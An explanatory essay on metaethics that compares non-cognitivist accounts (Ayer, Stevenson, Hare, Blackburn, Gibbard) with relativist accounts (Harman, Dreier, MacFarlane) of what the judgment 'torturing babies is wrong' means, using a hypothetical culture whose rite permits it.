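# What "Torturing Babies Is Wrong" Means: Non-Cognitivism and Moral Relativism Compared

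## One sentence, two readings

"Torturing babies is wrong" is a moral judgment. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what such judgments mean and what, if anything, could make them true. Two metaethical theories, non-cognitivism and moral relativism, deny that the sentence states a fact that holds regardless of what people or cultures accept. Non-cognitivists think people use it only or mainly to express an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than to state a fact. Relativists think it is true or false, but only relative to the norms of a culture.

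Suppose Ana belongs to culture A, whose moral code (its norms about which actions are forbidden, permitted or required) forbids torturing babies. Ben belongs to an imaginary culture B, whose code permits it in a certain rite. Ana says, "Torturing babies is wrong." Ben, thinking of the rite, says it isn't.

- On the non-cognitivist reading, Ana voices her disapproval of torturing babies.
- On the relativist reading, Ana states that torturing babies is wrong by the norms of a culture, and if the norms that count are those of culture A, she states a truth.

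### Propositions, beliefs and attitudes

A proposition is the true or false content that a person asserts by uttering a declarative sentence. "Grass is green" and the German "Gras ist grün" express the same proposition. A sentence is truth-apt if it can be true or false, so "Grass is purple" is truth-apt even though it is false. "Is grass green?" and "Water the grass!" are not truth-apt. A person can refuse the command but cannot sensibly reply "That's false." "Torturing babies is wrong" has the same grammar as "Grass is green", but non-cognitivists think this is misleading and that the sentence has more in common with a command or a cheer.

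States of mind divide in a similar way, into beliefs and attitudes. Someone who believes the bath is hot takes the world to be a certain way, and is mistaken if the bath is cold. Wanting the bath to be hot is an attitude. It isn't mistaken if the bath is cold, and the natural remedy is to run the hot tap. Approval, disapproval and intention are also attitudes in this sense, which is narrower than the everyday one.

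The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* identifies two claims at the core of non-cognitivism. The first, about language, is that moral sentences do not express propositions and have no substantial truth conditions (a truth condition is what would have to be the case for a sentence to be true). The second, about psychology, is that the states of mind people conventionally express with moral sentences are not beliefs. Most non-cognitivists accept both claims, but some accept only one. Hermeneutic fictionalists think that Ana's sentence has truth conditions, but that speakers who utter it do not express a belief in what it literally means, any more than a storyteller does. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons hold that moral judgments are beliefs, though of a kind that does not represent the world.

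Current non-cognitivists also hold milder views than the textbook version. None of them thinks moral sentences are meaningless. Many let Ana call her sentence true, as long as "true" only affirms the sentence again, and many allow that she also expresses some belief in a secondary way.

### Reporting an attitude and expressing it

Non-cognitivists think that calling an act wrong is roughly like booing it. If Ana boos the torture of babies, she makes her disapproval plain, but her boo is neither true nor false. Loose summaries of non-cognitivism often describe it as the view that "That's wrong" just means "I disapprove of that," which is a different theory, usually called subjectivism. When Ana says "I disapprove of torturing babies," she is reporting on her own psychology, and her report is true if she does disapprove and false if she doesn't.

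In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the British philosopher A. J. Ayer used boredom to show that people can express a feeling without asserting that they have it. A man who says "I am bored" asserts that he is bored and usually expresses his boredom too. But he can also express it by his tone and gestures while he talks about something else, or without saying a word.

The difference shows up when speakers are insincere. Suppose Ana feels nothing about the torture of babies and condemns it only to please her neighbours. If her sentence reports disapproval, she has said something false about herself. If it expresses disapproval, she is insincere, like a spectator who boos a play she enjoyed, but she has said nothing false.

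The two readings also differ on what counts as contradicting the speaker. Ayer imagined someone who says "Tolerance is a virtue" and is told "You don't approve of it." This answer contradicts the speaker on the subjectivist theory but not on Ayer's, which holds that she made no statement about her feelings. Ordinary usage seems to favour Ayer, since the answer sounds like a charge of hypocrisy and doesn't address whether tolerance is a virtue. This counts against subjectivism but does not yet support non-cognitivism, because people who think tolerance is objectively a virtue would hear the answer the same way.

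Relativism is closer to subjectivism than to non-cognitivism. It replaces Ana's feelings with a culture's code, so her sentence becomes a claim that torturing babies violates that code, which a visitor could check by studying the culture. Ayer accepted that people sometimes use moral words this way. He noted that "That is wrong" may state that a type of conduct offends the moral sense of a particular society, which is an ordinary sociological claim. An anthropologist back from culture B could say in this sense that torturing babies in the rite "isn't wrong there" and still loathe the rite. Everyone in the debate can accept that people make such reports and that some are true.

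The dispute is about Ana's use of "wrong" to condemn something. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman called the relativist claim about this use "moral judgment relativism". His *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978) describes one version in which "wrong" works like "tall". George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall, period. On this view, an act can likewise be wrong only in relation to some set of moral demands.

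### Two senses of "descriptive relativism"

The relativism that rivals non-cognitivism is easily confused with "descriptive moral relativism", which in most texts is a claim about how far cultures differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026) defines descriptive moral relativism as the thesis that moral disagreements across societies are deep and widespread, and much more significant than any agreements. That is a matter for anthropologists, so "empirical relativism" is a clearer name. The rival of non-cognitivism is the thesis that moral sentences state truths or falsehoods relative to the norms of a culture or group. Because it treats moral sentences as descriptions of a sort, it can be called "descriptivist relativism", or "relativism" for short.

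Strange customs alone do not establish empirical relativism. *Ethical Relativism* (Brandt, 1967) counts a moral disagreement as fundamental only if it would survive complete agreement about the act being judged. Brandt's example is a group that approves of children killing their parents at a certain age. If its members think their parents' welfare in the afterlife depends on it, they may share a principle with people who are horrified by the practice: treat your parents in whatever way their long-run welfare requires. The two groups would then disagree about the afterlife rather than about morality. The same could be true of culture B if its members thought the rite spared the babies something worse. We therefore assume that Ana and Ben agree about everything that happens in the rite and everything that results from it, but still disagree about whether it is wrong.

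Even if culture B were real and many disagreements like this one existed, relativism would not follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* compares this to the origin of human beings, about which people have held very diverse views without anyone concluding that there is no single correct account. An opponent of relativism can say that Ben's culture is wrong. A non-cognitivist can also accept the diversity and describe it as people disapproving of different things. Brandt thought it evident that empirical relativism implies nothing about what ethical statements mean.

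The inference fails in the other direction too. Suppose that every actual society accepted the same moral code. Kagan observes in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that a relativist would presumably say the code could have been different, and that moral principles are therefore contingent. An imaginary culture B is enough for the relativist, because the theory also covers what would make Ben's sentence true if Ben existed. A real culture B may be hard to find. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of empirical relativism point to prohibitions against killing innocents and provisions for bringing up the young as similarities across cultures, and Brandt reported that social scientists of the 1960s saw universal disapproval of homicide and cruelty. Such findings don't refute relativism as an account of meaning, but they weaken a common reason for believing it, because most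 arguments for relativism start from deep disagreement between cultures.

People also use "relativism" for the advice to tolerate the practices of other cultures. That advice is itself a moral judgment, and someone could consistently accept both empirical and descriptivist relativism while rejecting it.

### What draws people to both views

Moral realists hold that some moral sentences are true regardless of the speaker's state of mind or the community's norms. Error theorists, of whom J. L. Mackie is the best known, agree that moral sentences are meant to state facts of this kind, but hold that there are no such facts and that the sentences are therefore false.

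Many people share Mackie's doubt. If wrongness is a property that acts have independently of all human responses, it is unlike anything we can see or measure. But few want to conclude that "Torturing babies is wrong" is false. Non-cognitivists avoid this conclusion by denying that Ana was trying to state a fact about such a property. Relativists avoid it by taking her to state a more modest fact, about what is wrong relative to a moral standard. Persistent disagreement strengthens the doubt. Ayer remarked that when people on opposing sides each "know" by intuition that they are right, no empirical test can decide between them. Ana and Ben, who agree about every detail of the rite, are in this position. Realists can reply that ignorance, habit and self-interest keep people from seeing moral truths, but any ignorance on Ben's part must concern something other than what happens in the rite.

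The open question argument has been at least as influential. Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, directed it against every attempt to define "good" in other terms. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as some other expression, say "pleasant".
2. Then anyone who asks "This is pleasant, but is it good?" is confused about the meaning of a word, like someone who asks whether a certain bachelor is unmarried.
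3. But a competent speaker can ask the question without any confusion. It is an open question.
4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant", and the same test defeats every other proposed definition.

Moore also tried a more elaborate definition, that to be good is to be what we desire to desire. But we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire a thing, and this is a different question from whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Moore concluded that "good" stands for a simple property that nobody can define. The argument carries over to other moral words, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes with the question "it maximizes pleasure, but is it right?" Someone who asks "Torturing babies causes terrible pain, but is it wrong?" may seem heartless, but does not seem to misunderstand the word "wrong".

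Moore's last step assumes that "good" stands for a property. Without that assumption, the failure of all definitions doesn't show that it stands for an indefinable one. Moore considered and dismissed the possibility that the word has no meaning, but a word can have a meaning without naming anything. Non-cognitivists say that moral words work this way. If people use "wrong" to express disapproval, then no description of an act, however full, amounts to calling it wrong, so the question of whether it is wrong will always stay open.

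The argument helps relativists against definitions on which moral questions have one answer for everybody, such as the definition of "wrong" as "productive of less happiness than some alternative". But it can also be used against relativists. Ana can ask, "Our code forbids torturing babies, but is it wrong?", and this question seems no more confused than the others. Ayer used the point against the theory that "right" means "generally approved of", because one can say without contradicting oneself that some generally approved actions are not right.

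The usual reply is that competent speakers can doubt even a correct analysis. People who know both words can wonder whether water is H2O, even though it is. That example concerns what a word picks out, not what it means, but David Lewis argued that equivalences of meaning can also be far from obvious to the speakers who follow them in practice. A relativist can say the same of the hidden reference to a code. But a defender of the happiness definition can give this reply too, so a relativist who relies on it needs another argument against that definition. The reply also implies that an open question doesn't prove that "wrong" fails to name a property, though many non-cognitivists still take such questions as a sign that moral words have an element of meaning that descriptive words lack.

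### Where the two views came from

Relativist ideas go back to ancient Greece, but the modern debate grew out of anthropology. The sociologist William Graham Sumner defended a form of relativism in *Folkways* (1906), and the anthropologist Franz Boas and his students, among them Ruth Benedict and Melville Herskovits, made it influential. Benedict suggested that "is morally good" means "is customary", which is a thesis about meaning and not only about customs. The Finnish social scientist Edward Westermarck brought the anthropology into philosophy, with a theory that is neither clearly relativist nor clearly non-cognitivist. In *Ethical Relativity* (1932), he held that a person who makes a moral judgment does not affirm that she feels an emotion, and may feel none, but that her judgment can be called true if she tends to feel approval or disapproval of the act. Modern non-cognitivism began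 in the same years but from different concerns. C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards proposed in 1923 that "good", in its ethical use, serves only to convey emotion. Ayer took up the idea to defend logical positivism, the doctrine that a sentence which is not true by definition has factual meaning only if observation can bear on its truth. Moral sentences looked like a counterexample, but Ayer argued that they state nothing.

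## How non-cognitivists explain the sentence

### Ayer's exclamation marks

Ayer gave the simplest account. He thought that moral words add nothing to the factual content of a sentence. If Ana tells a man "You acted wrongly in torturing that baby", the only fact she states is that he tortured the baby. The word "wrongly" expresses her horror, as a tone of voice could. Her general sentence, "Torturing babies is wrong", doesn't report that anyone has tortured a baby, so it states no fact at all. Ayer would have written it as "Torturing babies!!", with exclamation marks whose shape and thickness show, by convention, that Ana feels "a special sort of moral disapproval".

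Moral words are also used to arouse feelings and stimulate action, and Ayer thought some do this more forcefully than others. "It is your duty to tell the truth" has the force of a command. "You ought to tell the truth" is less emphatic, and "It is good to tell the truth" is little more than a suggestion. Ayer could tell moral words apart by the feelings speakers ordinarily express with them and the responses speakers hope to provoke.

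Some moral words have more factual content than this account gives "wrong". An emotivist (a non-cognitivist who, like Ayer, takes moral words to express emotion) can say that calling a soldier brave both cheers him and describes him as something like fearless, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. "Cruel" plausibly works the same way, so if Ana called the rite cruel, she would be describing it as well as condemning it.

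### Stevenson on influence

Ayer wanted to protect a general doctrine about meaning, whereas the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), started from what people do with moral words. He mostly discussed "good", and set three requirements for any account of it. People must be able to disagree about what is good. Goodness must have "magnetism", meaning that anyone who recognises a thing as good becomes more inclined to act in its favour. Scientific method alone must not be able to settle what is good. The definition of "good" as "approved of by most people" fails the last two requirements, since a person can recognise that most people approve of something without becoming more inclined to favour it, and a vote would settle what is good.

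Stevenson thought people use moral judgments mainly to influence others. When you tell a man that he oughtn't to steal, you aren't informing him that people disapprove of stealing. He may already know that they do and still see nothing against stealing, in which case you will feel that you have failed to convince him. Stevenson compared the difference between older theories and his own to the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it.

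A speaker's purposes change from one occasion to the next, however, and the meaning of a word should not change with them. Someone can say "I am loaded down with work" to share news, to hint that a visitor should leave or to get sympathy. Stevenson therefore distinguished the use of a word to influence people from its emotive meaning, which is a lasting tendency, acquired through the history of its use, to produce feelings in people or to result from them. "Old maid" and "elderly spinster" differ only in emotive meaning. A man who says "old maid" innocently will still offend the woman he is talking about. Similarly, "wrong" keeps its emotive meaning when Ana condemns torture among friends who already agree with her and whom she does not want to influence.

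Stevenson offered "I do like this; do so as well" as a rough paraphrase of "This is good". The matching paraphrase of Ana's sentence is "I disapprove of torturing babies; do so as well." The first half may look like a report of her attitude, which would make this a form of subjectivism. Stevenson did allow that moral judgments partly describe, but he thought such words chiefly express the attitude and so help to spread it. A mother who tells her children "we all like to be neat" is encouraging them to like it, not reporting a finding. The second half is misleading too, because a command appeals to the hearer's conscious efforts, and nobody can start liking a thing just by trying. "Good" and "wrong" work by suggestion and direct attention to the object rather than to the hearer's feelings about it.

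This lets non-cognitivists explain the diversity that relativists start from. One person's "This is good" sways a second person, who says it to a third, and eventually the members of a community share roughly the same attitudes. Distant communities influence each other less, so their attitudes differ. Cultures A and B could have come to differ over the rite in this way, without either having discovered or overlooked a fact.

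Stevenson expected critics to reply that someone who asks whether a thing is good wants to know a truth, not to be influenced. He answered that he did not understand what this truth was supposed to be about, which won't persuade anyone who thinks they do understand. R. M. Hare shared Stevenson's doubts about moral facts but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought that emotivists had confused what we do by saying something with what we do in saying it. By saying that torturing babies is wrong, Ana may persuade Ben, annoy him or have no effect on him. Even if he is unmoved, she has condemned the torture of babies in saying it, and a theory of meaning should explain what condemning something consists in.

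### Hare's universal prescriptions

Hare answered that Ana prescribes. The logical positivist Rudolf Carnap had already suggested that "Killing is evil" means the same as "Do not kill", and concluded that moral knowledge and error were impossible. Hare wanted to keep the link with commands while leaving room for moral reasoning.

In Hare's theory, a sentence has prescriptive meaning if it entails at least one imperative, alone or together with factual premises. It has descriptive meaning to the extent that the factual conditions for applying it correctly define its meaning. Moral sentences can have both. "Torturing babies is wrong" entails "Do not torture babies", though Hare never said it was itself an imperative. If the people of culture A agree on what makes acts wrong, one of them can learn something about an unfamiliar practice by hearing another call it wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia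 of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* describes prescriptive meaning as primary for Hare, because the standards behind a moral word vary with the context while the word's use to guide action does not.

An ordinary command can concern a single occasion. "Shut that door" commits the speaker to nothing about other doors. A moral judgment, Hare thought, always rests on a principle. Bennett (1960), in *Moral Argument*, states the thesis compactly: a judgment is a moral one only if the speaker accepts some universal principle that entails it when combined with a true statement of the non-moral facts. Ana's condemnation of Ben's rite might have this structure:

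1. Let nobody cause a baby severe pain for the sake of a ceremony.
2. The rite causes a baby severe pain for the sake of a ceremony.
3. So let nobody perform the rite.

Anyone who accepts the first line condemns much more than Ben's rite. Suppose Ana's own people brand babies at a naming feast. She must then condemn the branding, withdraw what she said about the rite, or find a relevant difference between them. That the branding is her own people's custom is not a relevant difference, because a universal principle may not mention particular people or cultures. Her principle also covers similar acts in the distant past and any she might be tempted to commit herself.

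A universal principle can still be narrow, though. "Always give true evidence on oath" covers fewer cases than "Always tell the truth" but is just as universal. Ana can therefore permit a surgeon to hurt a baby to save its life, provided she permits it in every relevantly similar case. In *The Language of Morals*, Hare (1952) thought that people refine their principles this way all the time. His example is a learner driver who has been taught always to signal before stopping. When a child leaps in front of the car, he keeps both hands on the wheel instead of signalling, and from then on he accepts the rule with an exception for emergencies. Hare thought that anyone who chooses something for a reason has already begun to act on a principle.

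The demand for consistency also explains supervenience, a feature of moral talk that causes trouble for realists. Two acts cannot differ in wrongness unless they differ in some other respect. If wrongness is a further property of an act, it is hard to see why it should never vary independently of the act's other features. Hare needs no such property to explain this, because a person who condemns one act and approves of another, while granting that the two are exactly alike, is prescribing inconsistently.

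But consistency doesn't determine which principles to adopt. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) called universalizability a logical thesis from which no substantive moral conclusions follow. Ben can consistently prescribe that everyone perform the rite. Ana could adopt the principle "Let nobody torture babies unless the code of their own culture permits it", which passes Hare's test because it doesn't refer to any particular culture. She would then have to excuse Ben, and her own people too if their code changed to permit torturing babies.

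Hare hoped to get further by asking what people can sincerely prescribe once they imagine themselves in the other person's position. In his example, a creditor wants his debtor imprisoned but owes money to somebody else. If he says that he ought to imprison his debtor, he accepts a principle under which his own creditor ought to imprison him. Hare thought the argument worked even on a creditor with no debts, who would still have to prescribe his own imprisonment in case he ever fell into the debtor's position. Ben, likewise, would have to be willing to be tortured if he were the baby. A fanatic might be willing, and in 1963 Hare admitted that the argument did not work on such a person. His later attempts to answer the fanatic led him to a form of utilitarianism, on which moral thinking requires giving equal weight to everybody's preferences. Many critics found it implausible that so much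 could follow from the meaning of "ought". The more modest claim, that moral judgments carry commitments about similar cases, doesn't depend on those attempts.

### Blackburn on why attitudes look like facts

People often call moral claims true, which was awkward for Ayer's original theory. In a later passage, quoted in the Gifford Lectures, he still denies that ethical statements describe anything, but grants that someone who wants to assent to an ethical verdict may legitimately call it true.

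The British philosopher Simon Blackburn turned this sort of concession into a project he named quasi-realism. He starts from attitudes alone and tries to explain why people who have them are entitled to talk as if they were describing moral facts. Harold (2008), in *Can Expressivists Tell the Difference Between Beauty and Moral Goodness?*, reports that the basic idea starts with an imagined language in which people can express approval and disapproval only with operators like "hurrah" and "boo". Ana's sentence would become B!(torturing babies), where "B!" marks disapproval. Serious people would soon find this language too poor, because they would want to say that two attitudes clash, that holding one commits a person to another, or that someone's attitudes could be improved. One solution is to invent a predicate, "wrong", to go with the disapproval, and to treat "Torturing babies is wrong"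 as if it were a judgment, which people can doubt, support with reasons and call true.

That explains why Ana's sentence has the same grammar as "Grass is green". She isn't making a mistake by using this grammar, because people with only attitudes to express would have good reason to adopt it. Much of the later dispute is about the harder question of whether they would also be entitled to talk of moral error and moral knowledge.

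The stance Ana expresses also involves more than a boo. *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists* (Björnsson and McPherson, 2014) quotes Blackburn as connecting the vocabulary of right and duty with states of mind that prepare us to insist on things and to be hostile to others. Besides disliking torture, Ana is prepared to demand that other people refrain from it and to turn against those who don't.

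### Gibbard's norms and plans

Early non-cognitivists were clearer about which accounts of moral meaning they rejected than about their own. Expressivists such as Blackburn and the American philosopher Allan Gibbard claim that a moral sentence means what it does because of the state of mind it expresses. Gibbard has developed this view most systematically.

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard identifies the state of mind that a moral sentence expresses as the acceptance of norms. A system of norms works like a moral code, with actions described in plain factual terms. To a first approximation, someone who calls an action irrational expresses their acceptance of a system that forbids it. Gibbard then explains moral judgments through judgments about which feelings are rational. An act is wrong, roughly, if it would be rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others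 to resent that person. So when Ana calls torturing babies wrong, she expresses her acceptance of norms that call for the torturer to feel guilty and for everyone else to resent the torturer.

Few people have a complete system of norms in mind when they speak, so Gibbard asks instead which combinations of facts and norms a judgment rules out. For a simple example, we can leave guilt and resentment aside and count as wrong whatever the norms forbid. Suppose the only open question about the rite is whether it hurts the baby, and there are only two systems of norms. The strict one forbids hurting babies and permits everything else, and the lax one permits everything.

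| Fact | Norms | Status of the rite | Does "The rite is wrong" rule out this pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rite hurts the baby | Strict | Forbidden | No |
| The rite hurts the baby | Lax | Permitted | Yes |
| The rite does not hurt the baby | Strict | Permitted | Yes |
| The rite does not hurt the baby | Lax | Permitted | Yes |

Gibbard represents the content of the judgment as the set of pairs it excludes. Factual sentences have the same kind of content. "The rite hurts the baby" excludes both pairs in which the rite is painless, whatever the norms, and "Hurting babies is wrong" excludes both pairs with the lax norms, whatever the facts. A person who accepts both sentences has excluded every pair except the first, and so has to accept that the rite is wrong. Gibbard can therefore explain how a belief and an attitude together support a moral conclusion, which Ayer could not explain by treating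 moral words like exclamation marks.

"The rite is wrong" also implies that the rite hurts the baby, but only because this small model has just two systems of norms. If we add a third that forbids every ceremony involving babies, a person can think the rite both painless and wrong. The full model pairs every way the world might be with every complete system of norms.

Ana and Ben can both read the table and agree that the strict norms forbid a painful rite and the lax ones permit it. But Ana's judgment consists in excluding the lax norms, which Ben refuses to do, so her sentence isn't a report about norms.

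In 2003 Gibbard replaced norms with plans. Each pair now combines a way the world might be with a plan for what to do, and the most complete plans, which he called hyperplans, cover every possible circumstance. For moral judgments, the relevant plans concern feelings. As Björnsson and McPherson put it, to think that John's act was wrong is to plan to resent him for it and to plan to feel guilty if one is John. Ana would thus plan to resent Ben if he takes part in the rite, and to feel guilty if she is Ben and has taken part.

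Gibbard argued that people need to make plans, consider them from others' points of view and prepare for situations they may never face. A language for doing this would work much like our talk about what people ought to do, so it is reasonable to think that our talk is such a language. He could also explain supervenience, because a plan covers circumstances that the planner can describe, and two situations with the same description get the same plan. The argument makes a good case that a planning language would be useful, but it is less clear that we speak one, since realists can reply that a language for stating moral facts would guide planning just as well.

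Others doubt the psychology, because it seems odd that Ana should have to form a plan for being Ben, whose upbringing and beliefs she doesn't share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ayers (2022) suggests instead that Ana decides, in the third person, that Ben is not to take part. This requires that one person can make decisions for another, which Ayers defends with ideas from the study of group agency.

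### Which attitude is the moral one?

Ayer wrote of a "special sort" of disapproval without saying what was special about it. Every later non-cognitivist has to answer that question, because people disapprove of many things they don't think are wrong. A sports fan may boo her own team for playing badly without thinking the players immoral, and Ana may find a building hideous without blaming anyone for it. A realist can say that "ugly" and "wrong" stand for different properties, but a non-cognitivist has to explain the difference by the attitudes the words express. Saying which attitude is the moral one is known as the specification problem.

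Stevenson began to distinguish moral approval from mere liking. Someone who merely likes something is pleased if it prospers and disappointed if it doesn't. Someone who morally approves of it feels a rich sense of security if it prospers and is indignant or shocked if it doesn't. Stevenson called these examples rough and inaccurate.

Gibbard's appeal to guilt and resentment is more exact, and it gets many cases right. Someone who wants you not to do a thing, but insists that he wouldn't hold it against you if you did, doesn't seem to think it wrong. Still, the two emotions may not be the right ones, or may not be enough:

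- Guilt may itself involve the thought that one has done wrong, in which case the explanation is circular.
- A person could plan to resent somebody for an innocent act simply because the resentment would have good effects, without thinking that the act was wrong.
- The philosopher Shaun Nichols has argued that children judge acts wrong before they have the concept of guilt. Gibbard replies that such children have only "near-moral" concepts.
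- According to Blackburn, one can object to guilt on moral grounds, and a person who did so would still be making moral judgments.

David Merli raised a more general difficulty in 2008. Suppose another society has a word for criticising much the same acts that we call wrong, and its members argue about much the same hard cases. However, they respond to wrongdoing with contempt and shame rather than resentment and guilt. Most of us would translate their word as "wrong" and think that we could agree or disagree with them about morality. If so, guilt and resentment cannot be essential to moral judgement. The theorist could appeal to plans to punish instead, but a society might never punish, preferring to prevent wrongdoing by reasoning with people. Each time the theorist broadens the description of moral attitudes to include such societies, it comes closer to including the sports fan's attitude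 as well.

Blackburn thinks there is little point in looking for a strict definition of moral attitudes. People express their ethics through anger, disdain or colourless administrative rules, and he attributes this variety to the many forms that human emotion and motivation take. He may be right, but Harold, following Alexander Miller, points out that a theorist without a strict definition still needs a loose account of why moral and aesthetic attitudes usually seem so different. Disdain for an act is not always a judgment that it is wrong, and Blackburn needs a way to identify the cases in which it is.

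Harold tries to distinguish moral attitudes from others by what happens when people disapprove of their own attitudes. In his example, Adam condemns all torture, but he also disapproves of any condemnation that makes no exception for cases where complying would have worse results. If Adam comes to believe that torture sometimes has better results than the alternatives, he ought to give up his blanket condemnation. Betty prefers the poet Ogilby to Milton, then learns that the critics whose judgment she respects all favour Milton. She disapproves of her own taste, but she doesn't seem obliged to stop admiring Ogilby, perhaps because aesthetic attitudes depend on first-hand experience in a way that moral ones don't. By this test, Ana's attitude to torture is moral if she would have to give it up once she disapproved of it. The test may separate morality from taste, but probably not from prudence.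 Someone who decides that her enthusiasm for an investment is foolish should also give it up, even if nothing about the investment is immoral.

Björnsson and McPherson give up the search for a single attitude. In a typical judgment that an act is wrong they find five features:

- aversion to the act;
- acceptance of the judgment, as opposed to a mere feeling that the act is wrong;
- readiness to argue with people who disagree;
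- grounds of a certain kind, namely that the act intentionally harms or endangers others, or that it crosses a boundary on which social cooperation depends;
- social hostility, which ranges from withholding small kindnesses to ostracism and violence.

The hostility extends beyond people who torture babies to people who see nothing wrong in others doing it. Björnsson and McPherson suggest that these features occur together because the combination protects cooperation. Aesthetic judgments differ from moral ones in that they depend on how things strike us and guide choices such as which films to see.

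They use the same idea to explain why we count the society of contempt and shame as making moral judgments. If moral talk serves to align people's conduct and attitudes, it is useful to treat anyone it could influence as a participant in the discussion, even if one of the five features is missing or takes another form. We should become less willing to do this as the differences grow, and we do seem to. Philippa Foot imagined a man who thinks it good to clasp one's hands three times a day, apart from any further point or effect, and we hesitate to call that a moral view.

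This is the most complete of the answers, though it rests on conjectures about human psychology that Björnsson and McPherson admit need empirical testing. They also have to drop the traditional non-cognitivist assumption that the parties to a moral disagreement share one type of attitude and direct it at different things. An opponent may prefer the simpler view that moral judgments differ from other judgments in what they are about, so that no special attitude is needed. Relativists are not automatically better placed to offer this view. Björnsson and McPherson note that Merli's difficulty also applies to those who take judgments of wrongness to be beliefs about how acts relate to our attitudes, since they too must say which attitudes count.

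## How relativists give the sentence truth conditions

Non-cognitivists start from the state of mind that Ana expresses. Relativists start from the conditions under which her sentence is true, as most theories of meaning do for "Grass is green". Their basic rule is short:

"X is wrong" is true relative to N if and only if N forbids X.

For relativists, "X is wrong", where X is an act or a kind of act, is true relative to a moral code N if and only if N forbids X. "X is not wrong" is true relative to N if and only if N does not forbid X. So if culture A's code forbids a rite and culture B's code does not, "The rite is wrong" is true relative to A's code and false relative to B's.

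Relative truth is no stranger here than it was with "tall". Stojanovic's *Relativism* gives the example of the Eiffel Tower, which is at rest relative to the Palais de Chaillot and moving relative to the Sun. People say "It isn't moving" without naming a frame of reference, and what they say is true.

Someone can accept the rule without being a relativist. As Stojanovic points out, a person could hold that the truth of moral sentences depends on a code and also that only one code is right to use. Relativists deny that only one code is right, so they have to say whose code counts, how it affects what the sentence means, and what makes a set of norms the code of a culture.

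### Whose code?

An agent relativist judges an act by the code of the person who does it, and an appraiser relativist by the code of the person passing judgment. In *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism*, Suikkanen imagines someone saying that it would be wrong for Andrew, an American, to carry a concealed handgun. For the agent relativist, whether this is true depends on the standards of Andrew's American community, while for the appraiser relativist it depends on the speaker's own standards.

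Suppose Ana visits culture B and takes part in the rite beside Ben. According to agent relativism, she acts wrongly and he does not, though they do the same thing to the same baby. According to appraiser relativism, both act wrongly by culture A's code and neither does by culture B's.

Agent relativism goes beyond the truism that duties vary with circumstances. Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France, but Harman noted that both may be subject to the same principle of driving on the side that law and custom designate. What he called normative moral relativism requires that two people be subject to different moral demands, with no more basic moral demand on both of them that explains the difference.

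Ana's original sentence is awkward for agent relativists because it mentions no agent. The natural reading is that anyone who tortures a baby violates the code of their own culture. If culture B exists, her sentence is false on this reading, even though her own code forbids all torture of babies. An agent relativist could reply that her sentence is a rough generalisation, like "Dogs have four legs", which is true despite a few exceptions. But then she has not condemned the exceptions, which include the rite she wanted to condemn.

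Under appraiser relativism, she can condemn it by standards Ben does not share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, appraiser relativism is also the more common view.

### One rule of use, many contents

Most relativists don't think "wrong" is ambiguous, with one meaning in culture A and another in culture B, even if each speaker's own code counts. "Bank" is ambiguous because English speakers learn two separate meanings for it, and knowing the one about money doesn't help them understand the one about rivers. "I" isn't ambiguous, although it stands for a different person with each speaker. A child learns the single rule that "I" stands for whoever is speaking, and can then understand the word when a stranger uses it.

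The philosopher David Kaplan called the rule for a word its "character" and what the word contributes on a particular occasion its "content". In Stojanovic's example, Inma says "I live here" in Paris and Tarek says it in Tbilisi. The sentence has the same character both times, but its content is that Inma lives in Paris when she says it and that Tarek lives in Tbilisi when he says it.

"Illegal" also follows one rule while its content varies, since an act is illegal if the law of the relevant place prohibits it. Someone who has learned the word can ask what is illegal in a country whose laws she doesn't know. If "wrong" works like this, Ana and Ben use the same word by the same rule and differ only in the moral code they apply. A translator should then translate a word in Ben's language as "wrong" if it follows that rule, even if his people apply it to very different acts.

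Speakers readily admit that "illegal" depends on a legal system and will name the system if asked, but many would resist being asked which moral code "wrong" depends on. So relativists have to say that "wrong" depends on a code in a way its users often don't notice.

### Where the code enters

Contextualists hold that the code helps determine what the speaker says. James Dreier defended such a view in *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990), mainly because he thought it would explain why moral judgments motivate people. His version uses the individual speaker's moral outlook, while David Wong and David Copp have proposed versions that use the standards of the speaker's community.

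In an older form of relativism, moral sentences describe the speaker's community. When Ana says "Torturing babies is wrong", she says that her community's moral standard forbids it. In Dreier's version, the speaker's moral code picks out a property of acts, and the speaker ascribes that property without mentioning the code. Suikkanen illustrates this with Peter, who thinks that only acts producing the most happiness are permissible, and Julia, who thinks that only acts a fully virtuous person would do are permissible. When Peter says "Eating meat is wrong", he says that eating meat fails to produce the most happiness, while Julia, using the same words, says that a fully virtuous person would not eat meat.

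The change helps with the worry that torturing babies would stop being wrong if Ana's people came to approve of it. Suppose the code of culture A now forbids causing severe pain to the helpless for no benefit to them. On the older view, torturing babies would no longer be wrong after the change in attitudes, because her community's standard would no longer forbid it. On Dreier's view, Ana's present code has already fixed which property she means by "wrong". Torturing babies would still have that property, so she can truly say that it would still be wrong. People who had grown up with the new code would use "wrong" for a different property.

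Truth relativists think that "The rite is wrong" expresses the same proposition whoever utters it, and that the moral code matters only when someone assesses whether that proposition is true. Kölbel's *Indexical Relativism versus Genuine Relativism* distinguishes "indexical" relativists, who trace all relativity to sentences that express different propositions on different occasions, from "genuine" relativists, who find relativity in the propositions themselves. John MacFarlane developed genuine relativism most fully in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014).

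For cultures, the two views can be written as follows:

- Contextualism: "X is wrong", used in context *u*, is true if and only if N(*u*) forbids X.
- Truth relativism: "X is wrong", used in context *u* and assessed from context *a*, is true if and only if N(*a*) forbids X.

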